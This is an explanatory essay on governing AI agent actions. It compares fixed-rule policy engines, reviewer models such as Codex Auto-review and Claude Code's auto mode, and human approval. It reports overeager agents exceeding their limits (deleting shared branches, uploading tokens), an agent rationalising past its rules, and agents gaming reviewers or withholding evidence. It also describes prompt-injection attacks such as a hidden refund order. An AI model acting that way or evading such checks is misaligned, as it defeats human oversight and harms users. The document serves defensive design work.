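# What language models should and should not decide in the oversight of AI agents

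## How an agent's action is checked, and where a language model can take part

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change files, accounts or other systems. Unlike a chatbot, it can pay a refund as well as answer questions about one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a system that carries out a task given in ordinary language through a series of actions, with the language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as it goes. A customer-service agent might fetch a support ticket, look up the customer's account, draft a reply, check the draft against a policy and send it. Given the same ticket again, it might take a different route. An agent's route can have a few steps or thousands.

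That flexibility makes agents useful, but it also means that no test before release can cover everything an agent will do, so companies check actions as the agent proposes them. The errors they want to stop are often ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the AI company's coding agent, mentions cases where the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes these errors to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended.

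### Output, decision and action

A language model on its own produces only text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates the model's output from the decision and the action that must follow before that text can move money or delete a file, and treats each as a separate event with its own controls. In its example, a model at a government office that handles citizens' grievances writes "process the refund", which is output, a piece of information. A planning component adopts the sentence as the next step of its plan, which is a decision. Software then calls a payment tool with credentials that can move money, which is the action. No official wanted the refund. Someone had hidden the instruction in a scanned attachment, which is an example of prompt injection, the planting of text to make a model follow someone else's instructions.

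If the software passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command, the three events become one, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that such a system has no governance, whatever its guardrails. That claim is strong, but the system does need a point at which an action can be refused. That point is in the harness, the software around the model. The model proposes or selects an action, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, and the harness sets the conditions under which the proposal takes effect. A model can do well on a benchmark while the harness around it grants credentials far too broadly.

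### One tool call, from proposal to recovery

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out old customer records. The agent finds 1,000 records with no activity for seven years. Forty of them belong to customers in a dispute with the company, and the legal department has put those records under a legal hold, an order to preserve material that a court or regulator may want to see. The list of holds is stored in a separate system.

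The chain starts when the agent asks the harness to carry out a tool call, meaning one action with definite arguments. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), a design for checking the actions of agents inside companies, breaks a proposed action into seven parts: who is acting, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the evidence submitted and the time. Somebody or something has to turn a vague instruction such as "clear out old customer records" into those fields. This step, normalising the request, already involves judgement, because "clear out" could mean delete, archive or strip of personal details, and "old" could count from the last purchase or from the day the account closed. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches of a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server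 when the user may have meant only the local copies.

The next step is to examine the evidence, which for the customer records would include the company's retention schedule, the register of legal holds, and perhaps an approved change ticket and proof of a recent backup. A language model could retrieve the rules that apply, summarise the documents, and flag inconsistencies between them. For example, the customer database might mark an account as closed while the hold register lists the same customer under an open matter. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sort evidence by type. Each rule names the type of document it requires, and only an accepted document of that type satisfies it, so ten weak documents cannot replace one approved change record. Their verifier also checks authority, freshness, signatures and contradictions. A copy of the hold register exported three weeks ago should fail the freshness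 check.

Someone or something then decides whether to approve or block the action. Darapaneni and colleagues and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues both use three answers: allow, deny and review. Review means escalating the decision to a higher authority, usually a person, because an action can be permissible and still too consequential to go through unattended. How selectively the check can block actions depends on how the agent groups them. If all 1,000 deletions come in a single call, the check can stop the forty harmful ones only by stopping the 960 harmless ones too. If they come one by one, the 960 can go ahead.

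A refusal matters only if it is enforced, so that the agent cannot get around it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the check, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes one way to enforce compliance. The model picks from a finite list of action types, a checker that is not a language model decides, and a trusted adapter turns approved proposals into real tool calls. Even then, the facts can change between the check and the action. For example, the lawyers might add a forty-first hold after the decision but before the deletion runs. Security engineers call this gap "time-of-check to time-of-use", and according to Darapaneni and colleagues, agent frameworks rarely check a second time.

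An agent whose action is refused also needs an explanation, and a model could write it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when a request from its coding agent, Codex, is denied, the agent receives a rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or else stop and ask the user. Once the records agent has the reason for its refusal, it can easily find a safer path, which is to delete the 960 and leave the forty.

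The system should log the result of every check. Darapaneni and colleagues specify a record that includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the source of the instruction, the documents retrieved, the model version, the permission that enabled the action, the time and the reasons. An auditor can use such a log to replay a past decision, re-running it on the recorded inputs and rules to show that the result is the same. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues store the matched rules and a fingerprint of the policy version when each decision is made, so nobody needs a language model to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. A model could still put the log into plain words for readers who do not know the rule identifiers.

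Later review can catch what checks on single actions tend to miss. Kaptein and colleagues observe that reading a database is innocuous, but reading it and then e-mailing someone outside the company may be a leak, which can't be detected from either step alone. In the customer-records task, a reviewer reading the log might notice that the agent copied the whole table to a scratch folder before it deleted anything. This review also involves summarising and flagging, but over a record that may be thousands of steps long. It can detect a problem and raise an alert, but only after the actions have been taken.

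The last step is recovery. Darapaneni and colleagues want every tool with a reversible effect to come with a compensating action, which is an operation that undoes the effect. They warn that "reversible" is a judgement about the world, not the database, because people will already have read an e-mail by the time its sender recalls it. If four of the held records were deleted, a language model could propose the recovery steps. The obvious proposal, restoring the table from last night's backup, would bring back those four records but also the 960 that the company meant to delete. Recovery steps have side effects of their own, so each should enter the chain again as a new proposal.

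### The means of checking

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code evaluates, always giving the same answer for the same inputs. One example is "Never delete a record whose number appears on the hold register." OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives another, for the web addresses that Codex may reach. If an allow rule and a deny rule both match an address, the deny rule takes precedence. A policy engine is software that evaluates such rules and returns a decision. Companies can adopt an existing one, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA) or Cedar, instead of writing their own. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) surveys several recent systems that apply fixed rules to agents. In one, Progent, a deterministic procedure checks every tool call against rules that cover tool names and arguments.

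A sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files, networks and commands that an agent can reach. As OpenAI explains for Codex, every process that a command starts stays inside the same limits. A sandbox could keep the records agent out of the payroll system, but within a table that the agent has permission to edit, it could not block changes to held records while allowing changes to ordinary ones.

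A reviewer model is a language model, called separately from the agent, that approves or blocks an action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode uses a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces auto mode as the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A monitor is also a language model, but it reads the record of an agent's work, during or after the task, and raises alerts rather than approving actions.

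Finally, the system can show the proposed action to a person and wait for approval. Kaptein and colleagues grant that a person who sees the accumulated context can exercise judgement that no policy function can replicate. But they doubt that a reviewer with a lot of text to read and little time does more than rubber-stamp the action, so they see when to ask and what to show as the important design choices.

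### Advising, filtering and deciding

Most real systems combine several of these checks. The final boundary is the last check whose approval lets an action take effect, and it can differ from one action to another. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without further review, so the sandbox was their final boundary. The other 720 went to a reviewer model, which approved 713 and was the final boundary for those.

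A language model advises when its output goes to a person or a rule engine that also has the underlying material. For example, a summary of a proposed deletion that mentions forty legal holds is advice if the approver can also check the register. A model filters when it controls what the decider sees. If the summary omits the holds and the approver sees only the summary, the approver signs off on the deletion without knowing the fact that should have stopped it. A model decides when its approval is enough to let the action run.

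Product names are a poor guide to which of these roles a model plays. The reviewer in Claude Code has a fast stage, which Anthropic calls a filter, and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the fast one flags. An action that the fast stage does not flag runs, so the "filter" has decided to allow it. A more reliable test is to suppose that the model is wrong and check whether any later step could still stop the action.

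### Two kinds of error

A false allow is an action that the check lets through but should have blocked or sent to a person. A false review is an action that the check sends to a person but could safely have allowed. The catch rate, often called recall, is the share of dangerous actions that the check stops.

Suppose the agent proposes its 1,000 deletions one at a time, and the check allows four of the forty deletions of held records and sends 48 of the 960 ordinary ones to a person. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide both kinds of error by the total number of cases, which gives a false-allow rate of 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and a false-review rate of 4.8%. The catch rate is the share of the forty held records that the check stops, which is 36/40, or 90%. Anthropic reports the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, which would be 10% here. The same four mistakes can therefore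 appear as 0.4% or as 10%, and the gap widens as dangerous actions get rarer. A check that allowed everything would have a catch rate of zero, but its false-allow rate on these records would be only 4%.

A check that referred all 1,000 deletions to a person would also look good on one measure, because it would have no false allows, but its false-review rate would be 96%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore report the two rates together.

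An unnecessary review takes up someone's time and delays the work, while a false allow here destroys evidence in a live dispute, possibly with no backup. For a single action, it usually makes sense to accept several unnecessary reviews to avoid one false allow. How many is harder to say, partly because unnecessary reviews can lead people to approve actions they should stop. Claude Code's users accept 93% of the permission prompts they get, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Someone who has just approved 48 ordinary records may well approve a held one too.

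When no person is waiting, the equivalent of a false review is a harmless action that the reviewer model blocks, and the same tradeoff applies. Anthropic's fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real overeager actions. Adding the second stage reduced the harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Whether Anthropic was right to accept this tradeoff depends on what the missed actions would have done.

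People who build and study these systems disagree about who or what should make the final decision on an agent's action. Some think fixed rules should decide and language models should only advise. Others think a language model can approve or block actions itself. A third view is that models should raise alerts and people should decide.

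## The view that fixed rules should decide and models should advise

People who hold this view are happy for a language model to read documents, summarise them and suggest what to do, but they object to letting an action run because a model approved it. In their designs, fixed rules determine whether an action runs, and a model's output is at most one of the inputs. Companies can already buy such a system. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a policy engine that runs outside the agent's code, intercepts each tool request and checks it against Cedar rules before allowing or denying it.

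### Separating the proposer from the approver

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues want to avoid what they call circular trust, where the component that proposes an action also certifies that it is permissible. In the grievance-office example, if the software asks the model that proposed the refund whether the refund is proper, the attachment with the hidden instruction is still in the model's input, and that instruction can lead the model to approve the refund as well.

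Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, take a similar position after reviewing 89 sources. An agent acts with the authority of a user or a company, but a stranger's e-mail may have prompted the action. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to check every tool call against what the user delegated, in addition to checking that the agent holds a valid credential.

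As stated, the circularity argument only rules out letting an agent approve its own actions. A reviewer model runs in a separate call, possibly on a different model with different instructions, so the argument extends to it only if text that misleads the agent can also mislead the reviewer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* defends that premise. In most agents, the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream proves where a passage came from. An attacker can copy even the markers that label a passage as a system instruction, because they are also text. The paper concludes that any filter that infers authority from content, including a guardian model reading the same stream, has a non-zero chance of mistaking an attacker's sentence for a real instruction.

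The theorem establishes only that the chance of failure is non-zero, which could mean one in a billion or one in ten. A company can learn how often a reviewer will fail only by running experiments. But the theorem does support the narrower claim that a company that needs a guarantee can't get one from a filter of this kind.

### A prohibition that holds however the request is worded

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form. Engineers fixed it with queries that send commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because language models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. David C advises designers to focus on safeguards outside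 the model that constrain what the system can do. For example, if code compares each payment with a spending limit, no wording in the request can change the comparison.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test of this idea with live attackers. Players of an online game tried to talk an AI banking agent into making a transfer it should not make, and a policy engine checked every transfer the agent attempted. Under a permissive policy, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%), and the model itself declined to attempt the transfer in about a quarter of cases. At the hardest level, where the policy was restrictive, none of 879 attempts succeeded, even though players in multiple sessions convinced the model that a transfer was authorised and urgent.

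However, the restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, which nearly guaranteed the zero result. The result does confirm that persuading the model doesn't change the engine's decisions. But a useful policy would also have to allow honest payments, and the comparison doesn't measure how well such a policy would distinguish them from fraud. Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the game, also notes that players chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

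*Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes authorisation security, which means that forbidden actions don't run, from overall safety. Fixed rules guarantee only authorisation security, since an agent with permission to send e-mails can still send a harmful one.

### Decisions that an auditor can re-run

Kaptein and colleagues give a reason for fixed rules that applies even if nobody attacks the system. They argue that nobody can verify the audit log if the same inputs can produce different decisions. If an auditor re-runs a past approval and gets a refusal, the auditor can't tell whether someone altered the log or the model answered differently the second time.

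A model can give different verdicts on the same query. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 50 authorisation queries to a model 20 times each, with identical inputs. When the model answered "allow" or "deny" directly, it gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 32% of the queries. On average, 87% of a query's runs matched its most common verdict, but an auditor still could not reliably reproduce many of the decisions.

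*Faramesh* (2026), which presents a control system for agents, notes that replay doesn't run the agent again or touch any outside system. The log therefore has to contain everything the decision depended on. With such a log, a company can also test a new policy before adopting it, by replaying old requests to see which past approvals would have become refusals. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports that replay reproduced all 7,500 harmless actions that its test system had carried out.

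With a fixed rule, an auditor can check that a verdict followed from the evidence, and can change one fact to see whether the decision changes. Both checks are harder when a model decides, even if its answers are stored. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that records every model response and, during replay, serves the recorded response instead of calling the model again, so the run comes out the same every time. This answers the simple form of the replay argument, because the log can establish what a reviewer model said. But the log can't establish that the verdict followed from the evidence, since the stored answer is all there is to check. Nor can the auditor use it to test the effect of changing one fact, because a changed prompt needs a fresh call, and the new answer may differ for reasons unrelated to that fact.

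### VeriWeave Govern's decision formula

VeriWeave Govern, the design by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, puts these arguments into a working system. It represents the seven fields of a proposed action as a tuple, or ordered list:

$$x = \langle a, o, r, p, c, E, t \rangle$$

For one of the customer records from the earlier example, $a$ is the identity of the records agent, $o$ is the operation (delete), $r$ is the record, and $p$ is the purpose (clearing out old data). The context $c$ holds facts such as whether the record is under a legal hold. $E$ is the set of documents submitted as evidence, and $t$ is the time of the decision.

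Each rule has a condition, an outcome (allow, review or deny), a list of the evidence types it requires and a version. Let $Q(x)$ be the set of rules whose conditions the request meets. Let $G(x)$ equal 1 if the request has accepted evidence of every type that those rules require, and 0 if not. The decision $D(x)$ is then:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{deny} & \text{if any rule in } Q(x) \text{ says deny} \\ \text{review} & \text{if not, and any rule in } Q(x) \text{ says review, or } G(x) = 0, \text{ or } Q(x) = \emptyset \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

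Suppose the company has two rules. One allows the agent to delete records with no activity for seven years, provided it has the retention schedule and a current copy of the hold register. The other denies the deletion of any record under a hold. If the agent has both documents, an inactive record with no hold matches only the allow rule, so the deletion goes ahead. An inactive record under a hold matches both rules, and the denial takes precedence. If the copy of the register is three weeks old, the verifier rejects it, $G(x)$ is 0, and an inactive record with no hold goes to a person.

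Suppose the agent proposes to anonymise the records instead. No rule covers anonymising, so $Q(x)$ is empty and the request goes to review. Without this condition, the request would be allowed, because an action that matches no rules has no evidence requirements to fail and $G(x)$ would be 1. Removing the condition raised the false-allow rate from zero to 12.8% on the paper's synthetic benchmark.

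### Why the three guarantees follow

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state three propositions about this formula. One of them, deny dominance, is that adding allow or review rules can never soften a denial. This follows from the formula's first line, which denies an action if any deny rule matches, regardless of the other rules or their order. In a system that applies the first matching rule, by contrast, an engineer who reorders the policy file could accidentally turn a refusal into an approval. One test case is a transfer of secret information outside the company, which matches both a deny rule and a review rule. VeriWeave denies the transfer and logs both matches.

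Evidence monotonicity means that taking evidence away can't turn a review into an allow. For a rule $q$ that requires the evidence types $T_q$, the check is:

$$G_q(x) = \bigwedge_{\eta \in T_q} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists e \in E : \text{type}(e) = \eta \text{ and } A(e) = 1\right]$$

Each required type $\eta$ must have at least one document $e$ that the verifier has accepted, written $A(e) = 1$, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. Removing a document can make one of these conditions false, but it can't make a false one true. It can therefore change the decision from allow to review but not from review to allow, so an agent gains nothing by hiding a document.

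That proof assumes that the verifier judges each document separately, but VeriWeave's verifier also looks for contradictions between documents. Suppose the legal department sends a letter releasing a hold, then an e-mail reinstating it. If the agent submits both, the letter may fail the contradiction check, which sends the deletion to review. If the agent leaves out the e-mail, the letter may pass and the deletion may go ahead. Withholding evidence can therefore create an allow, contrary to the proposition. To prevent this, the governance service would have to fetch the relevant documents itself. VeriWeave's architecture does draw evidence from governed sources such as change tickets and legal records, but its threat model also lets the agent manipulate the evidence it submits.

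Replay determinism means that the same request, policy version, evidence processing, acceptance threshold and treatment of time always produce the same decision, reasons and matched rules. This follows because the formula has no random step and no other inputs. An old request stays tied to the policy that applied at the time, so a later rule change doesn't make a correct decision look wrong. Each log entry also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, which exposes later edits. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite the whole chain, so the paper recommends keeping a checkpoint elsewhere.

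The guarantee applies only after the seven fields have been filled in. If a user said "clear out" to mean "archive" but it was entered as "delete", replay will reproduce the wrong decision.

### Complete evidence can still lead to a person

In one case, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran a software deployment to production, the live systems that customers use, through their system. The agent submits an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for rolling the change back. The verifier accepts everything, so $G(x)$ is 1, and no deny rule matches. But a rule for production changes has the outcome "review", which alone satisfies the second line of the formula, so the request joins a queue for an accountable person.

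This is deliberate, because evidence can establish that the prerequisites are in place, but not that somebody has accepted responsibility for the change. Unlike the deployment, a low-risk request to read and summarise an internal document can go ahead without a person once VeriWeave has a current, signed policy reference for it. Without the reference, even that request goes to review.

This form of the view leaves some final decisions to people rather than rules. For a production deployment, a person decides whether to approve the request. The rule ensures that the request reaches that person, and neither the agent nor any model advising it can waive this requirement.

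### What the models are left to do

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would still use language models for many tasks, including retrieving the relevant policies, summarising evidence, normalising requests, drafting policies and explaining why a case is difficult. But they would treat all the output as untrusted until deterministic controls have validated it.

How much protection the condition gives depends on the model's job. If a model fails to retrieve a rule, the policy matcher can still find it, because the matcher doesn't rely on the model's search. A bad explanation written after the decision can't change it. Normalising errors are harder to contain, because the fields determine which rules match. Code can verify that the "destination" field contains either "internal" or "external", but if a model wrote "internal" for an outside contractor, the wrong value would pass that check. VeriWeave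 reduces this risk by taking identity and context from trusted company systems where it can.

Ma and colleagues built a system around this step. A model fills in five fields for every tool call, such as whether the arguments match the user's request, and a fixed policy decides based on those fields. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but an attacker, Eve, has planted a note instructing the agent to send her the money instead. The model should mark the recipient as misaligned, and the policy then denies the payment. They also tested 95 malicious calls with injected text that revealed the fields and told the model which values to choose. The text lowered the risk rating in 16.8% of cases, but the alignment fields remained reliable and the policy blocked all 95 calls.

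That is an encouraging result for giving a model narrow questions. But as the researchers acknowledge, the policy engine can't verify that the fields are correct. If the model wrongly marked Eve's account as matching Alice's request, no later step would stop the payment, so the model would have made the decision even though a fixed rule came last. The fixed policy also recovers only part of the lost consistency. Across the 20 identical runs, the final verdict stayed the same for 42% of queries, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict directly. The full set of fields stayed the same for only 6% of queries.

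A model can also write the rules. AWS uses one to turn plain-language instructions into Cedar policies, and also analyzes the policies mathematically. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that enforces a new policy for each task. A model writes the policy before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so web pages and e-mails that the agent reads later can't influence it. However strictly the engine enforced the policy, a mistake in it would still apply to every action in the task. A person can read a company-wide policy before it takes effect, but reviewing a new one for every task would bring back much of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

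### The learned score inside VeriWeave

Even VeriWeave's own boundary includes a statistical judgement. To decide whether to accept a document, the verifier computes a trust score between 0 and 1:

$$s(e) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(e) + b)$$

Here $\phi(e)$ expresses the verifier's checks on the document, such as authority and freshness, as numbers. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training on synthetic examples, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. The verifier accepts a document of the right type if its score reaches a threshold, which was 0.76 in the reported results.

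The score ranks documents well. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable document chosen at random from the synthetic test data, it ranks the acceptable one higher about 98% of the time. But it is poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a document has an 80% chance of being acceptable. On average, the scores at each level differ from the actual share of acceptable documents by about 23 percentage points (an expected calibration error of 0.2253).

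The paper accepts this because it uses the score only as a pass mark and never as a probability. That is reasonable, but a company can't work out from a pass mark of 0.76 how many bad documents will get through. The weighted sum also lets a document's strong marks for authority make up for weak marks for being current, a kind of trade-off that the typed rules forbid between documents. Replay still works because the same document always gets the same score, but a repeatable decision can still rest on a learned guess about whether a change ticket is genuine.

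### Signed facts for irreversible acts

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes obtaining each fact directly from a source in a position to know it, instead of scoring documents. The idea comes from how institutions treat powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, but doesn't have to submit their reasoning for approval. Similarly, an agent could plan however it likes, but couldn't take certain high-risk actions until independent sources had attested to the facts.

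Many of these facts never appear in the tool call. A command to deploy software looks the same whether or not the software passed its tests, so a check of the command alone can't distinguish the two cases.

To make a deployment, the agent first tells a central service, the hub, what it intends to do. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the facts it needs. The agent then visits the testing pipeline, the code-review system and the security scanner, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles. Each oracle checks its own fact and signs a statement that contains the result, the oracle's name, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries the statements back to the hub. It can't forge them because it doesn't have the signing keys, nor can it reuse last week's, since the identifier and expiry time would be wrong.

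The hub rejects the request if a signature is invalid, an identifier doesn't match, or a statement has expired or is missing. Otherwise, it applies a fixed rule written in Cedar. In the example, the rule requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved comments, and a scan that found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. If the rule permits the deployment, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a signed permission limited to that action. It logs the decision with the statements, so an outsider can verify the signatures and apply the rule again.

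The hub also handles withheld evidence better. If an agent leaves out an oracle's statement because it is unfavourable, the hub rejects the request, whereas in VeriWeave a missing contradiction might go unnoticed. But VeriWeave sends a request with missing evidence to a person, who may know of a good reason for the gap. VeriWeave also requires a person to accept a fully documented deployment, while the hub lets it through, and the only human judgement comes from whatever reviews produced the two approvals.

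#### What the signatures leave open

Leaving the agent's reasoning unchecked has a drawback, which is clearest in Salfeld-Nebgen's second example, an AI agent that prescribes a controlled drug. The rule covers drug interactions, the licence, authorisation for that class of drug and the patient's age. For a patient transferred from elsewhere, it also requires a signed receipt showing that the release of the medical records went through the same process. No oracle attests that the patient needs the drug, so the agent alone decides this.

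Institutions tolerate unexamined reasoning from doctors partly because they train and license doctors and can punish them afterwards. Some institutions do examine reasoning. A judge usually has to give reasons, and an appeal court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. The comparison therefore better supports demanding evidence before an act than ignoring how the agent arrived at it. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes part of this, noting that the model can't verify that the agent's declared intent matches what the user wanted, and suggests human review for novel or unusual patterns.

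A signature also proves only who made a statement. If the security scanner is faulty or someone steals its key, the hub will accept a false result. A true result can also go out of date between the check and the action. The expiry time limits this risk but doesn't eliminate it. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, narrow the gap further. Their system issues a signed certificate for an approved action, and a separate component checks immediately before execution that nobody has revoked the certificate and that conditions haven't changed.

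Collecting several signed statements for every action is slow and takes engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen reserves the method for high-stakes acts. Someone in the organisation has to decide which acts those are and write a correct rule for each. The method won't catch an agent that splits a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps. Uchibeke gives the example of many small transfers that together exceed a limit, and Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Rules that take earlier actions into account can help. *Sapien* uses a policy language in which the agent's permitted next step depends on what it has already done and what data it has seen. A person or a model still has to foresee which combinations are dangerous and write them into the rules.

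## The view that a language model can approve or block actions

A company has to write its rules before the agent acts, and nobody can foresee everything an agent will do. People who hold this view think a language model can judge the actions that nobody foresaw, because it can read a rule in ordinary language, work out its purpose and apply it to a new case. Some would have the agent apply the rules itself before it acts. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead built separate reviewer models into their coding agents.

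### An agent that checks itself

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) models its agent on a conscientious employee. It cites research in organisational psychology that found people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone else enforces them. It concludes that an agent should consult the rules while deciding what to do, instead of leaving a policy engine to intercept the action afterwards.

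In their system, software fetches the relevant rules before each call to the model and puts them at the start of the agent's instructions. Some rules apply to every agent in the company, some to one workflow, some to one agent's role, and some only in special circumstances, such as a disruption at a supplier. Each rule comes with a reason, because the researchers expect a model to apply a rule more consistently when it is given the reason for it. Before any consequential action, the agent has to name the action, reason in writing about whether it complies with all the rules, and finish with "proceed", "self-correct" or "escalate". To self-correct, the agent revises the action and checks again. It should escalate to a person if no revision could make the action compliant, if the action can't be undone, or if the agent can't tell whether the rules allow it. The software logs the reasoning from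 each check.

The test used a supply-chain system for supermarkets, with four scenarios and ten runs of each. In one scenario, a purchasing agent tries to place a $45,000 order, but orders above $10,000 need a person's approval. The agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and all 19 of its escalations were justified. The check added about 0.65 seconds to each action.

One of the two errors involved the $45,000 order, which the agent should have escalated and didn't. (The perfect score for escalations excludes this run because it covers only the cases that the agent did escalate.) The other involved a supplier who was not on the company's verified list. Both times the agent had the right rules and recognised the conflict, but then, in the researchers' words, "rationalized a non-compliant conclusion", which a line of code that compares 45,000 with 10,000 would never do.

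The choice of scenarios also limits the test. Bandara and colleagues argue that a policy engine can't handle situations its rules don't mention, while a model can work from the intent of a rule. They may well be right about models, but their experiment hardly tests the claim. As evidence they offer the supplier scenario, in which an adversarial request that no rule described misled the agent. But the rule was to contact only suppliers on the verified list, so a database lookup would have caught the problem. The other three scenarios also depended on conditions that ordinary code could check, and the researchers report no trial of an external engine on the same cases.

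The main objection to this version is that the agent is judging itself, which is the circular trust that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues set out to avoid. The check is also a passage in the agent's prompt, which makes it what Kaptein and colleagues call voluntary compliance. The comparison with employees is weaker than it looks because people absorb an organisation's rules over years, whereas a model, as the researchers acknowledge, reads them afresh every time. They also acknowledge that prompt injection could lead an agent to reason its way to a forbidden action, and they recommend adding a deterministic layer where a company needs the same answer every time. With such a layer behind it, self-checking could still reduce how many bad actions an agent proposes.

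### A separate reviewer for Codex

Trębacz and colleagues give a different reason for not letting the agent approve its own actions. OpenAI optimises Codex to complete the user's task, which they think creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Their Auto-review feature uses a second model with the narrower job of deciding whether one proposed action should run. Because the second model runs in a separate call, OpenAI can also test and improve the approval policy without changing the agent.

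Auto-review depends on the sandbox. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but it can write only in the folder where the user is working and has no internet access. It doesn't need approval for anything within those limits. If a task requires more, such as a network connection or an edit to a file elsewhere, Codex can ask to go outside the sandbox. The user reviews these requests by default, but the reviewer model does so when Auto-review is on. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

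The reviewer therefore mostly checks what leaves the sandbox. Codex could open a file of passwords without review, since the sandbox lets it read almost everything, but it would need approval to send the passwords to a website.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though OpenAI reports that it rarely does. It then considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The policy is written in ordinary language, and a company can replace part of it with its own text. Among other things, it requires the reviewer to block actions that would send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for credentials or cause serious damage that can't be reversed. The reviewer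 gives the user's wishes a lot of weight and will approve some risky actions if the user has explicitly asked for them.

When the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, the software ends the agent's turn. Trębacz and colleagues added this limit partly because an agent might try to game the reviewer. Without it, the agent could keep rewording a bad request until one version got through.

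In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests it received. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the task and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

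### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code also sends some actions to a reviewer model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, but it applies several fixed rules first. It starts with the user's permission rules for particular commands. A matching deny rule blocks the action, a matching ask rule prompts the user, and most matching allow rules let the action run at once. If no rule matches, Claude Code automatically approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

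In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules because they would let most actions bypass the classifier. It restores them when the user leaves the mode. For example, a user may have allowed every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), or every command that starts with "python", which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't anticipate, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier.

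The classifier has its own lists of what to block and allow, written as ordinary sentences. A "soft deny" covers destructive actions that the user can authorise, such as a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. The authorisation has to be specific. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. A "hard deny" blocks an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment (data exfiltration), and companies can add others.

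If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. When a script runs unattended, there is usually no one to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the task. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a usable verdict.

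#### From preview to default

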